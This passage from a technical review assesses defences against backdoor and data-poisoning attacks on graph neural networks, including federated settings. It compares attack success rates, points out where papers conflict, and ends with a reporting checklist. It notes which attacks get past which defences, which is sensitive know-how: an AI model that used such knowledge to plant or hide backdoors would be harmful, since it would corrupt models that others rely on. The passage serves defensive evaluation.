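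GBHinder gets worse as the share of attackers rises from 10% to 50%, and the toy model shows why. If each honest client removes a fraction $d$ of $w$ in every round, then with $m$ malicious clients out of $n$, the shared weight stays below 1.3 when

$$d > 0.54 \times \frac{m}{n-m}$$

Honest clients have to remove about 13% of $w$ in each round if 2 clients in 10 are malicious, and 54% if 5 in 10 are. With 5 in 10, even perfect cleaning would leave $w = 1$ in the average, because the malicious half keep returning 2.

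An honest client's own model is less affected by the backdoor than the global model. Zhu and colleagues measured honest clients' models in the last round, before the server averaged them, and found that the attack success rate stayed low for every share of attackers they tested. A client should therefore use its own cleaned model in production, or clean the final global model once more first.

GBHinder takes extra time and memory. In a test on NCI1 with GTA and 30% of clients malicious, training took a client 0.5 seconds without a defence, 2.1 with FedTGE and 3.8 with GBHinder. The ASR was 19% with FedTGE and 12% with GBHinder. Sampling only 5% of the data and edges for GBHinder's extra steps reduced its time to 1.9 seconds but raised its ASR to 22%, making it slightly faster than FedTGE but less effective. Each client also has to store one extra model.

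The comparisons with FedTGE need care. *Fend for Yourself!* and *MULTIKD* both report an accuracy of 73.66% and an ASR of 72.91% for FedTGE on PROTEINS, but *MULTIKD* lists this result under UGBA and *Fend for Yourself!* lists it under NI-GDBA. The same conflict appears on DD, so at least one of the papers must have the wrong label. The papers also share three authors and some baseline figures, so neither counts as an independent check of the other.

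### A language model that rates edges and clients

*FedLSG* uses a large language model to judge both edges and clients. It works on node classifiers.

1. Each client scores its edges with fixed rules, such as whether the two ends have similar features and shared neighbours, and selects up to 256 suspicious ones.
2. Templates turn the numbers for each edge into short sentences. A small model on the client, trained to imitate the server's language model, scores them.
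3. The GNN gives suspicious edges less weight in message passing but doesn't delete them.
4. The client sends its GNN, a small set of extra weights for the scoring model, and statistics about its graph and its training.
5. The server's language model compares the clients' statistics and gives each client a trust score.

The statistics include the average number of neighbours and how evenly the labels are distributed. A bank may regard even these as confidential.

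The trust scores have little effect on the average. A client's weight before normalisation is

$$w_i = 1 - 0.08\,(1 - \tau_i)$$

where $\tau_i$ is its trust score, between 0 and 1. In the round with ten clients, suppose that the language model gives both malicious clients a score of 0 and every honest client a score of 1. The malicious share falls only from 20% to 18.7%. If *FedLSG* stops an attack, it must mostly do so by weakening edges.

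The main tests had 20 clients, 12 of them malicious, with the community split. The table gives ASRs in per cent.

| Attack and defence | CiteSeer | Pubmed | Flickr | OGB-arxiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPGBA, none | 92 | 93 | 87 | 95 |
| DPGBA, FedTGE | 35 | 21 | 28 | 46 |
| DPGBA, RIGBD at each client | 22 | 21 | 26 | 43 |
| DPGBA, FedLSG | 6 | 8 | 5 | 30 |
| UGBA, none | 100 | 94 | 83 | 100 |
| UGBA, FedTGE | 20 | 77 | 70 | 72 |
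| UGBA, RIGBD at each client | 16 | 59 | 0 | 8 |
| UGBA, FedLSG | 3 | 32 | 0 | 0 |

Accuracy was at most 1.1 points lower than the undefended model's. Another table in the paper gives 42% for UGBA on Pubmed in the same setting. FedTGE does much worse against UGBA here than in its own tests, perhaps partly because 60% of clients here are malicious. RIGBD beat it in all eight comparisons but reduced accuracy by up to 4.6 points.

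These results depend on the strong assumption that attackers can alter a client's data but the client still runs the defence correctly. In one experiment, the number of malicious clients rises from 10 to all 50. The ASR stays low even with no honest clients left, which is possible only if the defence works inside the malicious clients. A client that controls its own software could switch the defence off. The published algorithm also relies on each client to compute and upload its own weight for the average.

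The assumption is reasonable when the attackers are customers of an honest bank, because the bank will run the defence faithfully. Running RIGBD at each client is then also sensible. The paper also tests defence-aware versions of DPGBA and UGBA, which have full knowledge of the system but still change only the data, and reports only a slight increase in attack success rate.

How much the language model adds is uncertain. It receives the rule-based numbers as sentences, so it has little information that a formula couldn't use. Under DPGBA on Pubmed, a model with half a billion parameters left an ASR of 8.2% and one with 14 billion left 7.3%. Removing the whole trust estimate from the clients made the defence much worse, but this removed the rules and the language model together, so it doesn't show how much each contributes. Running the rules alone would be a fairer test and would take far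 less computation. The paper gives the computation required as formulas instead of running times.

### Choosing a defence

The table compares the four defences. Accuracy losses are relative to an undefended model under the same attack.

| | FedTGE | MultiKD | GBHinder | FedLSG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested on | Nodes | Graphs | Graphs and nodes | Nodes |
| Trust needed | Server, and clients' reports | Server with clean labelled graphs | Server only has to average | Server, and clients' software |
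| Sent besides the model | Node energies | Nothing | Nothing | Extra weights and graph statistics |
| Largest malicious share | 50% | Not stated | 50% | 100%, with data poisoning only |
| Data splits | Random, communities, uneven labels, uneven features | Even, uneven | Even, uneven labels | Communities, random |
| ASR with the defence | 2–60% | 0.1–10% | 2–19% with up to 30% malicious | 0–42% |
| Largest accuracy loss | 2.4 points | 6.3 points | 1.2 points | 1.1 points |
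| Main cost | Extra client training | Distillation on the server | Extra client training and a stored model | A language model on the server |

If the clients encrypt their updates so that the server can read only the sum, GBHinder is the only one of the four defenses that works as designed. It is also the best choice when the clients don't trust the server with their models, or when their graphs are very different, because it never compares one client with another. Every honest client should run it, since each one that doesn't makes the shared model harder to clean.

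If the clients trust the server and it has clean labelled graphs, MultiKD is worth testing on a graph classifier, alongside a control trained only on the labels. The clean graphs should cover every client's kind of data, because eleven graphs from one bank would reveal little about the other banks' data.

FedTGE is an option for a node classifier when the server is trusted, there is no clean data, and the clients are unlikely to send false energies. That last condition may hold when an intruder can change records but not the training software. In that case, running RIGBD at each client is a simpler alternative. FedLSG is better treated as an experiment until someone has tested its rules without the language model.

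Banks that train a model together using encrypted updates could each run GBHinder and use their own cleaned model. If the model classifies whole graphs, a bank with a few dozen clean graphs could also run GCleaner, which needs no access to anyone's updates, on the final model. Certified voting can then protect individual predictions against small triggers, whatever happened during training.

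## Judging whether a reported defence works

On Flickr, RIGBD reduced DPGBA's ASR to 0% in its developers' tests but left it at 86% in another group's. Both groups poisoned 160 nodes and used three-node triggers. An ASR from a single paper is therefore a weak basis for choosing a defence, but several checks can help a reader judge how far to trust it.

### Which test inputs count

An attack success rate (ASR) should exclude inputs that already belong to the target class, because a model that gives them that label is correct. Xu and colleagues excluded them in their 2022 federated tests, and *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* does the same. The tests of Opt-GDBA and BadImplant add the trigger to every test graph and count them all.

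Let $\pi$ be the share of test inputs that truly belong to the target class, and $a$ the ASR among the rest. If the trigger doesn't change the model's answer for the target-class inputs, and the model gets them all right, the ASR over the whole test set is

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{all}} = \pi + (1 - \pi)\,a$$

A perfect model with no backdoor has $a = 0$. On balanced two-class data $\pi$ is 0.5, so this model has an ASR of 50%. Given 100 triggered graphs, it correctly puts 50 in the target class, and all 50 count as successful attacks.

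A reader who knows $\pi$ can partly correct for this. The ASR among the other inputs is at least $(\text{ASR}_{\text{all}} - \pi)/(1 - \pi)$, and it is higher if the model gets some target-class inputs wrong. Opt-GDBA's 90% ASR on the evenly split BITCOIN test set therefore implies an ASR of at least 80% among the other inputs. The distortion shrinks as the number of classes grows, but it can still mislead. ENZYMES has six classes, so a perfectly accurate model with no backdoor would have an ASR of about 17%. Two of the three replaced triggers in the BadImplant paper had ASRs of 20% and 14% on ENZYMES, roughly what one would expect without a backdoor.

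Counting the whole test set also changes the ideal result for a defence. A fully repaired model should then have an ASR of $\pi$. An ASR of 0% would mean that the model never gives triggered inputs the target label, even when that label is correct.

The number of labels to choose from can have a similar effect. In *BadGCL*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied backdoors in continual learning, where a model trains on one task after another. Their main dataset, CoraFull, is a citation network with 70 classes, split into 35 tasks of two classes each. The attacker can interfere only with the first task. When the model was told which task an input came from and chose between that task's two labels, eight older graph attacks ended with ASRs of 50% to 55% on one victim system, which could suggest that the backdoors had partly survived. When the model had to choose among all 70 classes, the same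 attacks ended at about 3%.

The paper's definition of attack success rate (ASR) doesn't exclude inputs that already belong to the target class, and guessing at random between two labels would also give an ASR of about 50%. The higher figures are therefore what we would expect if the backdoors had disappeared completely.

### The same trigger on a clean model

Some triggers work even on an unpoisoned model. To measure this, a tester trains the same architecture on clean data and gives it the same triggered inputs. When Zhang and colleagues did this for DPGBA, the attack success rate was 35% on Cora and 5.4% on OGB-arxiv.

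Liu and colleagues point out that an attacker can make a trigger resemble the usual neighbours of a target-class node. Such a trigger can fool even a model trained without poisoned examples, so removing every poisoned example can only be expected to lower the attack success rate (ASR) to that of a clean model, not to zero.

Zhang and colleagues compare their results with random guessing, which is a poor baseline for a trained model. A Cora model with 83% accuracy misclassifies 17% of nodes. If its errors are spread evenly over the six wrong classes, it assigns only about 3% of other classes' nodes to the target class without a trigger. The trigger would then account for about 32 points of the 35% attack success rate (ASR). If that 35% includes nodes that belong to the target class, and the seven classes are equally common, the ASR among the remaining nodes is about 24% and the trigger accounts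 for about 21 points.

Knowing the clean model's ASR makes a defence's result easier to interpret. Suppose a trigger has an ASR of 95% on the poisoned model and 35% on a clean one. If a defence lowers the ASR to 35%, it has probably removed the backdoor, and the remaining successes are evasion. If the ASR falls to 0%, the defence has also either made the model resistant to the trigger or, possibly, stopped it from predicting the target class at all, so the tester should check the accuracy for that class.

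In *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma*, the PRAETORIAN defence found on average more than 90% of the poisoned nodes and trigger nodes, but deleting these nodes and retraining normally still left an average ASR of 66%. Training the model against them instead reduced it to 0.55%. Some of the 66% must come from poison that the search missed and some from evasion, and a clean-model control would show how much comes from each.

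### RIGBD in other tests

People who design a defence also choose the attacks and settings for its first test, so later tests by others are valuable. RIGBD has had several such tests.

| Source of the test | Data | Attacks | ASR with RIGBD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues (RIGBD's own paper) | Six datasets | GTA, UGBA, DPGBA | 0–0.34% |
| Zhang, Ma and Dai | OGB-arxiv | ECGBA; UGBA and DPGBA with correct labels | 0.01–0.19% |
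| | OGB-arxiv | BA-Logic | 93% |
| *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* | Several datasets | Attacks that attach subgraphs | Below 15% |
| | Several datasets | SPEAR | Above 60%, and above 89% on most |
| *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* | Four datasets | Fixed subgraph, GTA, UGBA, DPGBA | 0–96%, average 55% |
| Li and colleagues | CoraFull | BadGCL | 94–95% |

In the tests by Zhang, Ma and Dai, RIGBD stopped three attacks that left every label correct, so correct labels alone don't defeat it. RIGBD barely affected BA-Logic, which had an attack success rate of 98% against an undefended model. Enyan Dai co-wrote both the RIGBD and BA-Logic papers, so the test is not fully independent, but a mistake in running RIGBD is also less likely.

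Other defences failed too. On the same data, BA-Logic had an ASR of 95% to 97% against similarity pruning and two architectures designed to resist attacks, RobustGCN and GNNGuard. Zhang, Ma and Dai also designed four defences specifically against BA-Logic, but its ASR was still 80% to 92%. Attack designers have little incentive to perfect a defence against their own attack, so someone else might do better.

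*Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* mostly supports RIGBD's original claim for triggers that are attached subgraphs, but not for triggers in a node's own features. The second finding shows a limit on what RIGBD covers but doesn't cast doubt on the original results.

#### Two papers that disagree

The results in *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* are harder to reconcile with the original ones because both cover some of the same attacks and datasets. Although the average was 55%, RIGBD reduced the ASR to 0% in three of the 16 combinations of attack and dataset and left it above 90% in four.

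The paper suggests that RIGBD fails against small attacks. In its example, the ASR rose from 0.4% to 92% when UGBA poisoned 10 nodes instead of 40. However, a pruning threshold was also lowered from 0.5 to 0.1, so either change could be responsible. The same passage attributes the failure to high-intensity attacks, which is almost the opposite explanation.

On OGB-arxiv, GTA's ASR with RIGBD was 0.01% in one paper and 95% in the other. A smaller budget can't explain this gap, or the results on Flickr, because the number of poisoned nodes on each dataset was the same in both papers. The cause could be a difference in the attack's other settings, in RIGBD's settings or in the code. Finding it would require starting from one paper's exact configuration and changing one setting at a time.

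The defences used for comparison also need to be run as intended. *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* applied outlier detection and similarity pruning only to the training data, although defenders can also apply them to test inputs. With outlier detection, GTA's ASR on Cora was 98% in that paper and 0.04% in the RIGBD paper. Filtering only the training data leaves every test trigger in place, which probably explains much of the difference.

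#### Five defences against BadGCL

Li and colleagues tested RIGBD and four other defences on CoraFull with one continual-learning system. AACL, the only one of the five designed for continual learning, trains the model on correctly labelled decoy triggers. The first figure in each cell is for a model given the task's identity, and the second is for a model without it.

| Defence | ASR (%) | Loss of clean accuracy (points) |
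|---|---|---|
| None | 99.5, 98.7 | – |
| AGNNCert | 99.3, 98.5 | 0.2, 0.1 |
| AACL | 96.8, 96.3 | 2.6, 3.3 |
| Outlier detection | 96.5, 95.6 | 0.7, 1.4 |
| RIGBD | 94.9, 94.2 | 1.6, 2.7 |
| A2GBD | 91.8, 89.4 | 8.2, 9.1 |

None of the five defences came close to stopping the attack, and A2GBD, the most effective, also reduced accuracy the most. But BadGCL assumes an unusually powerful attacker, who can change the loss function and the weights as well as the data during the first task. RIGBD assumes that the defender controls training, so the results are weak evidence of how it would perform against an outsider who can only supply data.

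The paper also lacks a clean-model control. Its tables give the accuracy of unpoisoned models but not the ASR of BadGCL's triggers on them. This matters because BadGCL optimises its trigger against a clean model before any poisoning, so the trigger may already work as an evasion attack. If it does, cleaning the first task's data could not have stopped it.

The 99% ASR against AGNNCert is consistent with that defence's proof. Li and colleagues correctly argue that voting at test time can't erase an association the model has already learned, but a trigger below the certified size can't change the vote even if the model contains a backdoor. If the implementation was correct, the triggers exceeded the certified size for most of the nodes whose labels they changed. Li and colleagues don't report those sizes, so a reader can't tell whether the triggers were large or the guarantees were weak.

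### Attackers who know the defence

A defence-aware test lets the attacker design the attack around the defence. *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* claims that such attackers must either accept a low attack success rate against PRAETORIAN or make changes big enough to notice. The paper supports this with a theorem and five groups of experiments.

The theorem divides the change $\Delta$ that a trigger makes to the model's scores into two parts. $EI$ is the sum of the effects that the trigger's components have individually, and $IC$ is the extra effect they have in combination. If the total change is at least $\Theta$, then

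$$\|EI\| \ge \frac{\Theta}{2} \quad \text{or} \quad \|IC\| \ge \frac{\Theta}{2}$$

This is correct, but it holds for any two quantities that add up to $\Delta$. If two numbers add up to 10, for example, at least one of them is 5 or more. A detector can tell triggers from ordinary nodes only if ordinary nodes have smaller values, and the theorem doesn't show that they do. PRAETORIAN also uses scores that are easier to compute instead of measuring either quantity directly, so the claim depends on the experiments.

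In the strictest experiment, the attacker had a full copy of the defence. PRAETORIAN reduced the ASR from 98% to 0%, but clean accuracy was only 68%, compared with 72% without the defence. A model trained on a clean graph reached only 66% on the same test graph, so the triggers in that graph probably caused the low accuracy. The attacker failed to get the chosen label but still seriously reduced accuracy, which the ASR doesn't measure.

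The low-ASR half of the claim comes from clean-label attacks with one-node triggers. Their highest ASR with PRAETORIAN was 18.1%, down from 54% without it. That attack used ten poisoned nodes, and PRAETORIAN found only 28% of them.

The 18.1% ASR is an average over five runs, and individual runs may have differed greatly. It could mean one run at about 90% and four at 0%. The average precision for trigger nodes was exactly 80%, which would fit four runs with perfect precision and one in which the defence found no triggers. The 18.1% is also only the highest average among the attacks tested, which did not include BA-Logic, so it isn't an upper limit on what an attacker can achieve.

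The other half comes from experiments that made the attack larger and larger. On Cora, an ASR of 80% required at least 80 poisoned nodes or very large triggers, and clean accuracy fell by at least 10 points on average. The abstract gives this 10-point loss as a general result, but on Pubmed the average loss could be as little as 2 points, which an organisation might not notice.

On Pubmed, the claim therefore depends on someone noticing the added nodes. Reaching an ASR of 80%, for example, took 640 poisoned nodes. With a three-node trigger on each, the attacker would add 1,920 nodes, equal to about 12% of the training graph. The paper says a simple check of each node's neighbour count would reveal attacks on this scale. This is plausible, but the paper gives no detection or false-alarm rate for such a check.

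These defence-aware tests are still more thorough than those in most papers on graph backdoors. PRAETORIAN resisted several informed attacks, all designed by its own authors. A defender who wants a cautious estimate should use the 18.1% rather than the 0.55% average from the main tests, and should treat even the 18.1% as provisional until another group has tried to break the defence.

### A reporting checklist

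A report on a defence should include the following.

- The inputs that the ASR counts, and the ASR of the same triggers on a clean model.

- The attacker's budget, as the number of poisoned examples and as a share of the labelled training examples. For a clean-label attack, the share of the target class matters more. The report should also give the trigger size and the smallest budget at which the attack still works without a defence.

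- The number of random seeds and the result for each, or at least the worst one. Five runs are common in this field, and an average of 20% can mean that the defence failed completely in one of them. New seeds should change the data split and the poisoned examples as well as the model's starting weights.

- Clean accuracy for three models: one trained on clean data, the poisoned model without a defence, and the defended model. PRAETORIAN's average loss was only 0.6 points, but under GTA on Cora its accuracy was 77%, compared with 84% for a clean model. The undefended model had 76%, so the attack did most of the damage. Accuracy for each class would also show whether the defence has sacrificed the target class.

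- The size of the dataset and the number of triggered test inputs. If an attack fails on all $n$ inputs, the true ASR could still be as high as about $3/n$, with 95% confidence. A tenth of Cora, without the target class, is about 230 nodes, so a measured 0% is compatible with a true ASR of 1.3%. With 19 test graphs, it is compatible with about 15%.
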